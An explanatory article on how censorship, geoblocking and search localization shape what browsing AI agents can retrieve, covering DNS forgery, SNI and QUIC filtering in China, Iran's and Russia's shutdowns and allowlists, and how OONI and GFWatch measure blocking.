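# How Censorship, Geoblocking and Search Localization Change What AI Agents Can Retrieve

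## The path from an agent to a web page

A browsing agent is an AI system that runs searches and opens web pages to answer a question or finish a task. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all do this when a question calls for current information. The answer depends on the material the agent receives, and any intermediary between the agent and a page's author can change that material. Intermediaries include search engines, internet providers, and delivery networks that keep copies of websites close to their visitors. Governments order some of the interference, which is censorship in the usual sense. Some websites refuse visitors from certain countries (geoblocking), and some search engines adjust results to the user's place or language (localization).

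*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert et al., 2025) identifies four basic options for a censor: removing material at its source, preventing access to it, slowing access down, or monitoring who requests it. Unless removal succeeds, the page still exists somewhere, and whether an agent gets it depends on the route the request takes.

Suppose a dam has collapsed in a country with strict press controls, and the government has banned independent reporting of the death toll. State outlets report nine deaths, while a news site run by exiles abroad reports 140. A user inside the country asks an agent how many people died.

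### From the question to the page

The agent first turns the question into search terms. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, and it may send narrower ones after reviewing the first results. For the question about the dam, it might send the provider the dam's name plus "death toll".

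A search service then returns a list of links, usually with a title and a short extract for each. The service's operator controls that list. Encryption doesn't prevent interference at this point, because the service has to read the query to answer it. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes search engines that keep lists of restricted terms, normally because a country where they operate requires it.

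To open one of the links, the agent's machine first needs the site's numerical internet (IP) address. It sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that finds the address through the domain name system (DNS). Internet providers commonly run the resolver that their customers use. A provider ordered to block a site can have its resolver return an error, a false address or nothing, and equipment elsewhere on the network can forge a reply that arrives before the true one. Encrypted DNS protects the query on its way to the resolver, but it doesn't help if the resolver's operator gives false answers. In that case, a user can often switch to another resolver.

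Once the machine has the site's address, it opens a connection using TCP, the protocol that sets up a channel between two computers and delivers data over it in order. Every packet carries the addresses of its sender and its destination in readable form because routers need them to deliver it. An internet provider or a national gateway can therefore discard everything bound for a given address, or forge a message that ends the connection. Blocking by address is crude because one address may serve many unrelated sites. The website can also use the sender's address to roughly estimate where the visitor is, which makes geoblocking possible.

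Next the two machines set up encryption with TLS, the protocol behind the "S" in HTTPS. The client first sends a message called the ClientHello. Many websites can share one address, so this message has to name the site the client is requesting, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The client sends it before encryption begins, so anyone on the route can read the site's name and cut the connection. QUIC, a newer protocol that does the work of both TCP and TLS, encrypts the ClientHello, but Hall and colleagues point out that an observer can derive the first keys from a value visible in the traffic.

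*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for hiding the site's name. The client encrypts its real hello message, which contains the name, and places it inside an outer one that shows only harmless values. An observer can then see which hosting provider the client is contacting, but not which of that provider's sites. However, an unencrypted DNS lookup reveals the name before the connection starts, and an address that only one site uses can also reveal it. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned more than 13 million domains and found the feature active on 1.1 million, so most sites' names still cross the network unencrypted. Cloudflare, a single delivery network, controlled 99.99 percent of the domains with the feature active.

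During the TLS setup, the server also presents a certificate, a signed statement confirming the site's identity. The client then requests a specific page using HTTP, the protocol for web requests and replies. The server replies with a status code (such as success, forbidden or not found) and usually some content. An intermediary can read and rewrite the request and reply over plain HTTP, but over HTTPS it can do neither without a valid certificate for the site.

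So the internet provider in the dam case cannot tell which article the agent opened on the exiles' site or change 140 to nine in transit. It can see that somebody is connecting to the site and block the connection. A government can get around the limits on reading and altering pages by forcing a certificate authority, one of the organizations that sign certificates, to issue a false one, as Hall and colleagues note. It can also require filtering software on the user's device. The site's operator chooses where encryption ends, often at a delivery network, which can then read the page and could change it.

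### Which machine fetches the page

A request's vantage point is the network and country it appears to come from. A person using an ordinary browser has the vantage point of their device, unless they use a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another place. An agent's vantage point depends on where the fetching happens, which AI companies arrange in three ways.

One way is to search an index, the company's own or a partner's, that a crawler (a program that collects pages in bulk) filled earlier. Nobody contacts the website while the user waits. OpenAI's search tool has live access by default, but developers can restrict it to stored results with a single setting. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers OpenAI models with a search tool that by default takes both results and pages from a snapshot of the web inside AWS, and goes to the live web only if the customer permits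 it. The same model can therefore have different evidence depending on which company serves it.

If the crawler worked from outside the country, national blocking has no direct effect on the dam question here. The agent can retrieve the exiles' report from the index only if the crawler collected it before the user asked and the index's owner has not since removed it. For an event a few days old, ordinary index lag may limit retrieval as much as censorship does. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that the index behind its page-reading tool may be out of date.

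The company's servers can also fetch the page live. In a version of Anthropic's API documentation from the time of its Claude 4.6 models, Claude supplies an address and Anthropic's system retrieves the text, sometimes from a recent cached copy. Google combines live fetching with an index. According to Google's *URL context*, the tool of that name checks an internal cache first and contacts the website only if the page is missing there. The published example of its output lists each address with a retrieval status, but not whether the text came from the cache or the website. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a full browser on a remote computer that can click, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes their laptop.

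When a server abroad fetches the page, the name lookup and the connection to the exiles' site both happen outside the censoring country. The national filter handles only the user's encrypted connection to the AI company, so the agent gets the figure of 140. It may have more trouble getting the government's figure of nine, because a state outlet might block foreign visitors and any site might block automated ones. OpenAI warns that a website can block its cloud browser even if the site works normally in the user's own browser. An answer that gives 140 without mentioning the government's nine is also incomplete, though not because of the ban.

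The remaining arrangement puts the browser on the user's device. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser built in to the company's desktop app. Its *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that lets Claude operate the user's own Chrome, with the accounts the user has already signed in to. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar built-in browser and contrasts it with the remote cloud browser.

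In this case, every packet for the website leaves from the user's machine. The local resolver, the internet provider, the national gateway and any office firewall are all in its path, as they would be for a person browsing by hand. The exiles' site fails to load, or a different page loads at its address, while the state outlet opens normally. If the agent treats the failure as an ordinary dead link and moves on, it will answer nine.

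This is why only on-device browsing directly inherits the user's local network. With an index or a remote fetcher, that network carries nothing except the conversation between the user and the AI company. (A government can block that too, but then the user gets no answer at all, which is at least easy to notice.)

What an agent can open depends on where the browser runs, which may not be where the user is. Anthropic runs Cowork sessions in the cloud, but the built-in browser runs in the desktop app, so someone who directs a task from a phone while travelling still browses from the computer at home. A single product can also run search and page fetching in different places. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* covers a version of Claude Desktop that organizations run with a model from a cloud provider of their choice. In this version, the standard search runs on the provider's servers, while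 the fetch tool runs on the user's device. Someone who asked it about the dam could get a search result with "140 dead" in the extract but find that the page will not open. In coding sessions, the app also checks the domain against a blocklist on an Anthropic server before each fetch, and it refuses the fetch if the check cannot finish. Unless an administrator has turned the check off, a local block on that server stops every fetch.

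### Where the search service places the user

The vantage point determines which pages a request can reach. Search results can also depend on the user's assumed location, which the search service can get from two signals. The first is the declared location, which an application states on the user's behalf. Developers using OpenAI's search tool can specify a country, city, region and time zone, according to the manual from tidyverse, a family of packages for the programming language R. The second is the network location, which the service infers from the internet address of the request.

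ChatGPT can turn a user's location into part of the search query. OpenAI infers a general location from the user's IP address and may share that location, but not the address, with its search partners. If a user near San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, the query may include the words "San Francisco". A VPN can change the inferred location, and a saved memory of where the user lives can also influence the search.

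The user asking about the dam may therefore still get local results, even when the fetcher is abroad. OpenAI's servers could open the exiles' report, but a partner that has learned the user's country might rank local outlets first, and those outlets give the figure as nine.

### What the agent gets back

Interference can produce four results. An open refusal is an explicit denial of access, such as a notice citing a court order or a website's message that it does not serve the visitor's country. A technical failure is a timeout, broken connection or lookup error with no reason given. A substituted page loads at the right address but is not what the author published. A silent omission leaves material out of the search results or the answer with no sign that anything is missing.

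Wendzel and colleagues similarly distinguish overt censorship, which informs the user, from covert censorship, which produces misleading errors so that the user does not recognize it. Covert censorship is hard to identify because technical failures are common, and a timeout on the exiles' site looks the same whether a filter or a faulty cable caused it. HTTPS adds to these ambiguous failures. If an intermediary tries to substitute a page without a valid certificate, the client raises a security error and the page does not load. An agent is better off with no page than with a false one, but the cause is then harder to determine.

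Fetching tools can then remove any clues about what went wrong. The version of Anthropic's documentation cited above lists one error code, "url_not_accessible", for HTTP errors, so Claude can receive the same code whether a site forbids access or has deleted the article. If a different page is substituted, the tool may not report an error, because it did receive a page. Even when the agent notices a failure, it may not tell the user. AWS explains that when a page is missing from its cache, the model may either notify the user or build a response from the best information it has.

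Silent omission is the hardest of the four to notice because no request fails. OpenAI's search tool can list every address the model consulted, which is useful for checking an answer, but the list will not include an article that the search service left out. The agent may also be unable to find the article by trying addresses itself. To limit the risk of leaking private data, Anthropic lets its fetch tool open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or an earlier search result. If the search leaves out the exiles' site and the user does not supply the address, Claude cannot guess the address and open it.

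Lowering a report's search ranking can also hide it from an agent, without anyone deleting it. When an organization connects its own search server to Claude Desktop, the app uses at most ten results per search, according to Anthropic, so a report moved from eighth place to fourteenth no longer reaches the agent. In *Censorship Chokepoints*, Zhang and Sastry (2025) class silently manipulated rankings as "soft" chokepoints, which restrict information without destroying it. They rate these as hard to detect because the filtering resembles normal activity, while explicit blocking tends to be obvious and provoke complaints.

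A visible difference between two sets of search results may not reveal its cause. Hall and colleagues describe how Microsoft's search engine Bing was accused of censoring Chinese content for users outside China after it returned different results for sensitive terms in Chinese and in English. They suggest the difference could also have come from users' clicks. Most people who search in Chinese are in China, where they can click only on pages the censors allow, and those clicks may have made the permitted pages more popular for Chinese speakers everywhere.

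## Blocking and tampering by governments and internet providers

Fetching pages from a server abroad avoids most of the filters on the user's own network, but a page hosted inside the censoring country may still be filtered. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè report in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) that Iran's national filter acts on traffic in both directions, wherever it originates, as the Chinese and Turkmen filters do. A server in Virginia that opens a page hosted in Tehran can therefore trigger the Iranian filter.

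To block a request, a censor's equipment has to recognize it and then interfere with it. Wendzel and colleagues explain that recognition takes a lot of resources at national scale, so censors often run a quick check on all traffic and inspect only suspicious connections more closely. Methods that need few resources remain the most widespread. In *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit*, Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai (2026) compiled lists of blocked domains for 190 countries by checking volunteers' reports of failed connections against more than 500 million tests of their own. Every country they found blocking domains, except Oman, used DNS to do it.

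### Forged DNS answers

A censor blocks a site through DNS by reading the name in the lookup and supplying a false answer. The resolver may reply that the name does not exist (NXDOMAIN), and an agent that accepts this will conclude that the exiles' site in the dam example has closed down. The resolver may instead return an address that leads nowhere on the public internet, such as 0.0.0.0, so that the connection fails, or the address of a server that hosts a block page.

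China and Iran also inject forged DNS answers from equipment on the network route. Riedler and colleagues sent queries to addresses in both countries where no resolver was responding, and still received forged answers for 1,452 domain names in China and 4,337 in Iran. The Chinese answers contained random, unreachable IP addresses, while the Iranian ones contained private addresses such as 10.10.34.34. According to Aceto and colleagues, these private addresses lead to block pages inside Iran's domestic network.

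DNS resolvers can use extended error codes to report that a site is blocked. Of the resolvers that Riedler and colleagues could query directly, only one used such a code, and only for one domain. In practice, an agent cannot expect to tell a blocked site from a dead one by the DNS reply.

Encrypted DNS defeats both forms if the resolver is abroad and returns correct answers. Injection can also fail without it if the equipment receives only a copy of the traffic, because it can't remove the true reply.

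### Blocking by address

Address blocking requires very little inspection, since routers discard any traffic bound for an address on the censor's list. The client waits for a reply and eventually gives up, so the fetching tool reports a timeout. Wendzel and colleagues note that a censor can also send back a false error, such as "destination unreachable", using ICMP, the protocol routers use to report delivery problems.

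Moving the site to a new address gets around this kind of block, at least until the censor updates the list, but encryption and a different resolver don't help the user. The filter must also be on the path between the client and the site, so traffic that takes another route avoids it.

### Resets triggered by keywords or site names

Filtering equipment can break a connection by forging a TCP reset, the message one computer sends another to end their connection. The equipment inspects the first packet of data in each connection. On plain HTTP, that packet contains the site's name, the page requested and any search words in the web address. On HTTPS, it contains the ClientHello, with the site's name in the SNI field. If the equipment finds a forbidden name or keyword, it sends the client a reset that appears to come from the server, and the client closes the connection. The fetching tool then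 reports an error such as "connection reset by peer".

Because HTTPS hides the rest of the request, keyword filtering on the network works only on pages that still use plain HTTP. The censor has to block an HTTPS site entirely or let all of it through.

Iran blocks a banned HTTP request by returning a 403 ("forbidden") status and a banned HTTPS request by resetting the connection. China's national filter, the Great Firewall, resets the connection in both cases. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (Zohaib, Zao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the firewall keeps interfering for a short time after the first reset. An agent that retries immediately will probably fail again, and a request for a harmless page on the same server may fail too.

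Riedler and colleagues measured how often each kind of interference occurs. Some of their tests used echo servers, which send back whatever they receive, so any other reply must come from something along the route. Resets accounted for more than 95 percent of the interference with TLS connections to these servers. In tests of ordinary web servers, resets accounted for 66 percent, and nearly all the rest were timeouts.

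A connection reset is weak evidence of censorship because overloaded servers and local firewalls also send resets. The United States ranked among the ten countries with the most apparent blocking in these tests. Riedler and colleagues attribute this mainly to false positives from resets.

The Encrypted Client Hello standard defeats this kind of filter by hiding the site's name, but censors can block connections that use it. Uzbekistan blocked QUIC connections that used it in December 2024, according to Zohaib and colleagues.

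### QUIC filtering by China's firewall

Cloudflare estimated that QUIC carried over 30 percent of web requests in 2024. QUIC encrypts its first packet with a key that any observer can derive. On April 7, 2024, China's Great Firewall began deriving that key to read the site's name inside the packet. As of June 2025, Zohaib and colleagues knew of no other country doing this.

Researchers rented seven machines in China (four in Beijing, two in Guangzhou and one in Shanghai) and used six more abroad. They sent opening packets that named google.com across the firewall between these machines. None of the machines belonged to Google, so any blocking had to be triggered by the name, not the address.

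The firewall let the opening packet through. It then dropped everything the client sent to the same address and port for 180 seconds, but let the server's packets pass and sent no error. Over 90 percent of the blocks took effect within a second, though the slowest took 7.5 seconds. To a client, the connection appears to start and then stall.

Decrypting so many packets takes a lot of computing, so the firewall ignores any packet whose source port number is not higher than its destination port number, because such packets mostly come from servers. In an hour of traffic at an American university, that rule would have let the firewall skip about 70 percent of packets sent over UDP, the simpler protocol that QUIC runs on, and still catch 92 percent of QUIC opening packets. The firewall also can't read a site's name if the opening message is split across several packets. Chrome began sending larger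 opening messages in September 2024, which made the filter less effective.

Over a week in November 2024, China's blocking of QUIC connections peaked in the early morning and was lowest during the day, when the country's internet is busiest. Zohaib and colleagues suspected that the firewall was running out of capacity. To test this, they sent it extra QUIC packets at up to 1.5 million a second, and more of the forbidden connections got through. The same QUIC request can therefore fail at 4 a.m. and succeed at noon, even if the blocklist hasn't changed.

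To find out which sites were on that list, they tested 6,955,968 names from a ranking of popular domains. They tested each name ten times from Beijing, between 3 and 6 a.m. If the firewall blocked a listed name on at least half of attempts, ten attempts would miss fewer than one such name in a thousand. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the firewall blocked 58,207 of the names at some point. Of these, 35,443 were subdomains of googlevideo.com, which suggests that one broad rule covered them all.

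The firewall blocked 106,973 domain names through DNS and 102,216 through the SNI on HTTPS connections, far more than it blocked over QUIC. It blocked 11,854 names only over QUIC, but just 2,329 of those supported QUIC.

The practical effect on an agent is smaller than readers might expect from these numbers, because browsers normally fall back to TCP when QUIC fails. A site that the firewall blocks only over QUIC will therefore load after a delay. If a site is also on the HTTPS list, the firewall will reset the TCP connection. The study's machines in China were in commercial data centers, so home connections may behave somewhat differently.

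Russia used a cruder method in March 2022. Its filters blocked all connections that used the standard version of QUIC, went to the usual web port and opened with a large packet, regardless of the site requested.

### Throttling

A censor can slow a site down instead of blocking it. Network equipment recognizes traffic to the site by its address or name, then delays packets, discards some of them or limits the bandwidth. Zhang and Sastry class this as a "soft" chokepoint, like silently manipulated rankings, because users are less likely to notice it than an outright block. The fetching tool receives no error unless its own time limit runs out, and the user may blame the website.

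Programs may cope with throttling better than people. Before Iran's shutdown of January 2026, people in Tehran and several provincial cities reported severe slowdowns and apps that seemed connected but would not load. Aceto and colleagues examined traffic from Iran to Cloudflare from those days. Traffic that Cloudflare classed as human fell to about 35 percent of its reference maximum on January 4, while the share from bots rose. They suggest that poor connections made people give up but hardly affected programs. This explanation rests partly on field reports, and a public holiday on January 2 may also have affected traffic. If they are right, an agent that tolerates long waits could still retrieve a text article after its user had stopped trying.

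### Block pages and false certificates

An intermediary can insert a block page into an unencrypted HTTP connection. With HTTPS, it can only redirect the client to another server, usually through DNS, and this causes a certificate error. Many users in censored countries therefore see a security warning instead of the block page the censor intended.

If the block page loads, the tool may pass its text to the model as though it were the article. A page that names the law or authority behind the block is easy to recognize, but many are less explicit. Some block pages also come from companies rather than governments. Riedler and colleagues found company-branded block pages among their results because some of the servers they tested were inside corporate networks with their own filters. Matching against known block-page patterns confirmed 95 percent of the suspected block pages from echo servers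 but only 58 percent of those from ordinary web servers.

An intermediary that intercepts a connection with a false certificate poses as the website to the client and as the client to the website, and decrypts everything that passes between them. This is the only network method that could alter the text inside an HTTPS page, for example by changing 140 deaths to nine. It works silently only if the client trusts whoever signed the certificate, for example because an employer or a government had its own signing certificate installed on the device.

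Such interception seems to be rare on the open network. In nearly 486 million tests, Riedler and colleagues found 53 in which a server presented one certificate for the tested domain and another for all other requests. One server in Moscow did this only for an address belonging to the messaging app Signal, with a certificate valid for ten years. They did not establish who was behind it. Tests of this kind would miss interception on the user's device.

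### Shutdowns and allowlists

A government can also cut off nearly everything at once. In November 2019, Iran did this mainly by withdrawing routes, the announcements networks exchange about which addresses they can reach. Outside observers can see such withdrawals immediately. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, Iran left the routes in place and filtered traffic at its national gateway. This reduced international traffic by about 90 percent while the country still looked connected.

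The shutdown of January 8, 2026, during nationwide protests, worked in much the same way. Traffic began to fall at 16:30 UTC and had nearly stopped by 18:45, yet about 98 percent of Iran's IPv4 address space remained visible in the global routing system. At first the authorities also disabled landline services and much of the domestic network.

Access returned on January 26 through an allowlist, which blocks everything except approved services. Traffic stood at about a quarter of its earlier level. The approved services included Google, Bing, GitHub and ChatGPT, while Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X stayed blocked. If the dam had been in Iran, a user could have found the exiles' headline on Google but been unable to open the article. If ChatGPT had accepted the user's connection, it could have fetched the article from its servers abroad.

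Iran cut internet access again on February 28, when American and Israeli military operations began. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) reports that the blackout lasted 88 days and describes a gradual return of access by mid-June. Later that month, users still reported slower connections and had great trouble reaching Instagram and TikTok, even through VPNs (Habibinia, 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*). In early November, *Internet disruptions reported in Tehran* (APA, 2026) described outages in parts of Tehran and severe slowdowns elsewhere. It gave no cause, so these may have been ordinary faults.

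Russia uses an allowlist when it cuts off mobile internet. Kommersant's *Бань-ка по белому* (2026) reported that more than 60 percent of mobile sessions ran under these restrictions in the first half of the year. In July, only 30 percent of sessions in the Central Federal District, the region around Moscow, were unrestricted.

The digital ministry draws up the list from popular sites in Russia and proposals by public bodies, and the security agencies must approve it. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reported that the list held more than 900 services by November. The minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that mobile operators' technical limits left little room for more. The report's examples are all domestic, including the state services portal, the shop Ozon and the search company Yandex. A Russian user could therefore get an answer from an AI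 assistant on the list but be unable to open any source outside it.

Allowlists also let some banned material through. According to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026), the ministry began acting in August against allowlisted sites that carried such material, including advertisements for VPNs.

### What the fetching tool receives

Most of these methods produce an error that an ordinary fault could also produce.

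| Method | What the fetching tool receives | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Forged DNS: no such name | "Name not found" | Mistyped or expired domain |
| Forged DNS: unusable address | Timeout or refused connection | Server down |
| Forged DNS: address of a block page | Block page over HTTP, certificate error over HTTPS | Wi-Fi login page, wrongly configured site |
| Address blocking | Timeout or "destination unreachable" | Server or cable failure |
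| Keyword or SNI filtering | "Connection reset", usually just after the request | Overloaded server, local firewall |
| QUIC filtering | Stalled connection, then often a slower load over TCP | Network that handles UDP badly |
| Throttling | Slow or partial page, sometimes a timeout | Congestion, weak signal |
| Injected block page | Unexpected page, with a success or "forbidden" code | Office filter, the site's own refusal |
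| False certificate | Certificate error, or an apparently normal page if the device trusts the signer | Expired certificate, office security software |
| Full shutdown | Every outside connection fails | Power cut, provider outage |
| Allowlist | Approved services load and all others fail | Partial outage, restrictive office network |

Censors can also use several methods against one site. A browser in China may get past a forged DNS answer by using another resolver, but the SNI filter may then reset the connection. The error changes from "name not found" or a timeout to "connection reset", but the site remains inaccessible.

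### Where the filter is installed

China filters traffic mainly where its networks connect to the rest of the world. Zohaib and colleagues traced the QUIC filter to the backbone networks of two large carriers, ChinaNet and China Unicom. The filter sat at the same point on each route as the equipment that forges DNS answers. Users across the country therefore face broadly the same restrictions, though the QUIC filter caught more connections from Beijing than from Shanghai or Guangzhou.

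Russia installs filtering equipment, known as TSPU, inside internet providers' networks, and its regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls the equipment centrally. The equipment can filter traffic that hasn't reached the country's border, and the authorities can treat mobile and fixed connections differently.

In India, the central government and the courts issue blocking orders, and each provider carries them out with its own equipment. Providers have blocked several thousand websites, some by tampering with DNS and others by interfering with HTTP. A study that Zhang and Sastry cite found only one provider, Jio, that inspected the SNI. Two people in the same Indian city who use different providers can therefore get different errors for the same site, or one may get the page.

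European courts and regulators also leave the blocking to internet providers. Riedler and colleagues found 40 official blocklists from 26 countries, 22 of them European. The lists differ even when they are based on regulations that apply across the European Union. Among those lists, Lithuania and Estonia publish the longest and Germany publishes the shortest. An agent connecting from Vilnius may fail to open a page that loads in Berlin.

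### Collateral blocking

A block often removes more than its target. If a hundred shops and one pirate football stream share an IP address on a content delivery network, blocking that address takes all of them offline. Italy's Piracy Shield, an automated system run by the communications regulator, lets copyright holders request that sites and addresses be blocked within 30 minutes, which leaves little time to check what else uses an address.

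Encrypted Client Hello could make the problem worse, because a censor that can't see a site's name has to either allow every site on a content delivery network or block them all. Broad rules for domain names can have a similar effect, as with the apparent ban on everything under googlevideo.com.

One country's filter can also block traffic to and from another country. When Riedler and colleagues tested servers in Russia, they received the Russian national block page for 18,277 domains. They also received it for 3,695 domains when they tested servers in Kyrgyzstan, and for six in Tajikistan. They attribute this to some traffic between these countries and the West passing through Russia, where it gets filtered. Because the test requests came from outside Kyrgyzstan, it is unclear how many users there encounter these blocks. An agent in Bishkek that received such a page could easily attribute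 the block to the wrong government.

Outsiders can also cause collateral blocking deliberately. The QUIC filter acts on a single packet and doesn't verify the sender, so an attacker can forge a forbidden request that appears to come from someone else's address. In tests on their own machines, Zohaib and colleagues used one computer to make the firewall block UDP traffic between a machine in China and most of their foreign servers. The same attack could cut Chinese users off from DNS resolvers abroad. The researchers reported the weakness to China's national computer emergency team.

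### Reasons for blocking orders, and objections

Much official blocking is not political. The blocklists governments publish mainly concern gambling, and others cover phishing (websites that imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords), copyright, pornography and tobacco. Poland lists more than 365,000 phishing domains. An agent loses nothing when it cannot open a phishing site, and may avoid using a false source.

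Governments also cite security and public order. Iran justified its June 2025 restrictions as protection against Israeli cyberattacks. That reason is harder to apply to the January 2026 cutoff, which coincided with protests and extended to domestic services and landlines. Zhang and Sastry take no general position against censorship and accept that a state may have valid grounds, such as limiting disinformation at a tense moment. They also cite Spain, where the authorities used court warrants to seize domains connected with the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, and some providers blocked sites. A court's involvement makes an order easier to contest, but the blocked material is still relevant to someone asking about the referendum.

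The most common objection to blocking is its secrecy. Riedler and colleagues argue that the public cannot judge whether blocking is lawful or justified without knowing what is blocked. Russia does not publish its full list, but people can look up one domain at a time after passing a test meant to stop automated queries. Indonesia offers a download with some characters obscured and restricts the complete file to Indonesian IP addresses. Governments are most open about blocking gambling sites, the least politically sensitive category.

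Critics also object that the lists keep growing. Since 2020, Greece's list has grown from about 2,800 entries to nearly 10,000, and Denmark's from fewer than 800 to over 3,000. More entries don't prove abuse, since illegal gambling sites often reappear under new names. But somebody has to check each addition and remove it when the reason for blocking it no longer applies, and a domain may stay blocked because of what a previous owner did.

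## Measuring internet censorship

Few governments publish a full list of what they block, so researchers infer it by requesting pages and recording what comes back. The results depend heavily on where the requests come from.

### Direct and remote measurement

Direct measurement sends requests from inside the country being studied. The nonprofit Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) runs the largest project of this kind. Volunteers use its free app, OONI Probe, to test websites from their own phones and computers. According to OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship*, they have contributed more than 3 billion measurements since 2012, from 30,000 networks in 245 countries and territories. Anyone can download the results, usually almost as soon as a test finishes.

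A volunteer's phone normally uses the local provider and the national gateway, as an agent with an on-device browser would, so it encounters filters that act only on a provider's own customers. OONI compares the phone's result with that of a control request, the same request sent from a network believed to be free of interference. A difference between the two is an anomaly, which may or may not be deliberate blocking. Riedler and colleagues point out that a parental filter on the device, an office firewall, the internet provider and the website itself can all cause anomalies. Direct measurement also needs a willing person in the right place, and running tests can be risky during protests, when the data would be most useful.

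In remote measurement, researchers outside the country send requests to machines inside it. Censored Planet, a team at the University of Michigan, does this every day for more than 200 countries, according to Measurement Lab's *OMG3 report July2025* (2025). One of its tools, Satellite, asks resolvers for a site's address and compares their answers with those of control resolvers. Another, Hyperquack, connects to a web server or echo server in the country and names a sensitive site in the request. The server doesn't host that site, so it should react as it does to a harmless name. If the connection breaks only for the sensitive name, a filter on the route is the likely cause.

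Remote tests need no participants in the country, so they are easy to repeat. However, they work only if the filter treats incoming traffic like outgoing traffic. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) checked this for China in *A Wall Behind A Wall* by testing 10,000 popular domains in July 2024. The Great Firewall blocked about 479 of them on connections leaving the country but only 411 on most connections entering it. The 68 that a remote test would miss include google.com, nyt.com and docker.com. Henan province also has its own firewall, which ignores incoming connections, so remote tests can't detect it.

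Remote tests also miss most of the DNS blocking on internet providers' own resolvers. When Riedler and colleagues tried to recheck volunteers' DNS anomalies, they could reach only 1,112 of 32,217 resolvers, probably because many providers' resolvers answer only their own customers. Hyperquack can't detect IP address blocking, because its tests never use the sensitive site's address.

China's forged DNS answers are easier to measure remotely because the firewall also reacts to queries from abroad. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) describes a test of 61 domains through 124,728 resolvers in China. For nine of the domains, including those of ChatGPT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 97 to 98 percent of the answers were wrong. The same test found no blocking in Hong Kong or Macao. The firewall could have forged most of the wrong answers before the queries reached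 the resolvers, so the large number of resolvers adds less evidence than it seems to.

### OONI's Web Connectivity test

OONI's main website test is called Web Connectivity. Suppose a volunteer in the country with the collapsed dam runs it on the exiles' news site.

The app first identifies the device's DNS resolver by looking up a special name that reveals the resolver's address. Researchers need this information to interpret the rest of the results. OONI describes a test in Australia that showed the BBC's site as blocked because the volunteer's device was using a Russian resolver. A test can also miss local censorship, since a volunteer who uses Google's resolver won't encounter DNS blocking on the local provider's resolver.

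Next, the app looks up the addresses of the exiles' site using both the device's usual resolver and a second one, according to the developers' documentation on pkg.go.dev. It then contacts OONI's control server and starts testing each address. It tries to open a TCP connection, sets up encryption if the site uses HTTPS, and requests the page.

The control server makes its own lookup, connections and page request from an uncensored network. The app then compares its results with the server's, including the addresses found, whether the connections succeeded, and the page's status code, headers, length and title. OONI's *Web Connectivity* defines which differences count as signs of blocking.

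| Type of anomaly | Volunteer's result compared with the control |
|---|---|
| DNS | The lookup fails unexpectedly or returns addresses that don't match |
| TCP/IP | The device can't connect to the site's address, but the control server can |
| HTTP-failure | The page request fails, for example with a reset or timeout, but the control server gets the page |
| HTTP-diff | A page arrives, but its status code differs, or its length, header names and title all differ |

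The last rule requires three differences because news pages change all the time, and a change in length alone would trigger constant false alarms. The rule also makes the test poor at detecting changes to a page's content. If someone changed a death toll from 140 to 9 and left the title alone, the result would still be "OK".

The point at which a test fails can suggest the method of blocking. In February 2023, a volunteer in Pakistan tested the German broadcaster DW's website. The DNS lookup returned the correct IP address and the TCP connection opened, but a reset arrived immediately after the ClientHello, the message that names the site. An SNI filter would produce this pattern, although OONI warns against relying on a single test.

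OONI labels a block "confirmed" only when the result matches a fingerprint that someone has already reviewed, such as a known block page or an IP address that a censor is known to return in DNS answers. In March 2023, for example, a volunteer in Iran looked up Instagram and received 10.10.34.35, one of Iran's block-page addresses. Resets, timeouts and address blocks, which make up most real blocking, have no such fingerprint, so OONI labels them anomalies however often they occur.

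A researcher therefore has to look for a pattern, such as the same error on the same network week after week. In OONI's example, volunteers tested twitter.com on 228 networks in Russia between mid-February and mid-March 2023. Most of those tests showed anomalies, which is much better evidence of blocking than one failure among many successes. OONI's newer processing system estimates the likelihood that a site is blocked, down or working normally on a given network.

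Even a confirmed block may be weak evidence of current policy. In 2023, a network in India was still serving a block page for paktimes.com, although the site had closed and its domain was for sale.

### Counting what China blocks

Because the Great Firewall acts on incoming traffic, researchers can test enormous numbers of domains with a few machines of their own. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) describes GFWatch, a system that did this for DNS. GFWatch sent queries from an American university to two machines in China that couldn't answer DNS queries, so any answer had to come from the firewall. It then repeated the queries for blocked names from inside China. It tested each name at least three times a day because packets get lost and an overloaded firewall can miss some queries.

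Most of the names came from the registries' records of registered domains, so GFWatch could pick up new sites as they appeared. Between April and December 2020, it tested 534 million domains and found 311,000 blocked. About 41,000 of those seem to have been blocked by accident. For example, the rule against torproject.org, the site of the Tor anonymity network, also blocked mentorproject.org because that name ends in "torproject.org".

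The firewall could also take months to block a domain. The domain ccpcoronavirus.com entered the test list in April, but the firewall didn't block it until July. Hoang and colleagues took such delays as a sign that people as well as automated tools maintain the blocklist.

The GFWatch researchers found forged records for 77,000 blocked domains in popular public resolvers, including Google's and Cloudflare's. This can happen when a domain has a name server in China, because the resolver's query crosses the firewall and the resolver stores the forged answer for later users. An agent fetching a page from Virginia could then receive a false address even though its own provider is under no order to block anything.

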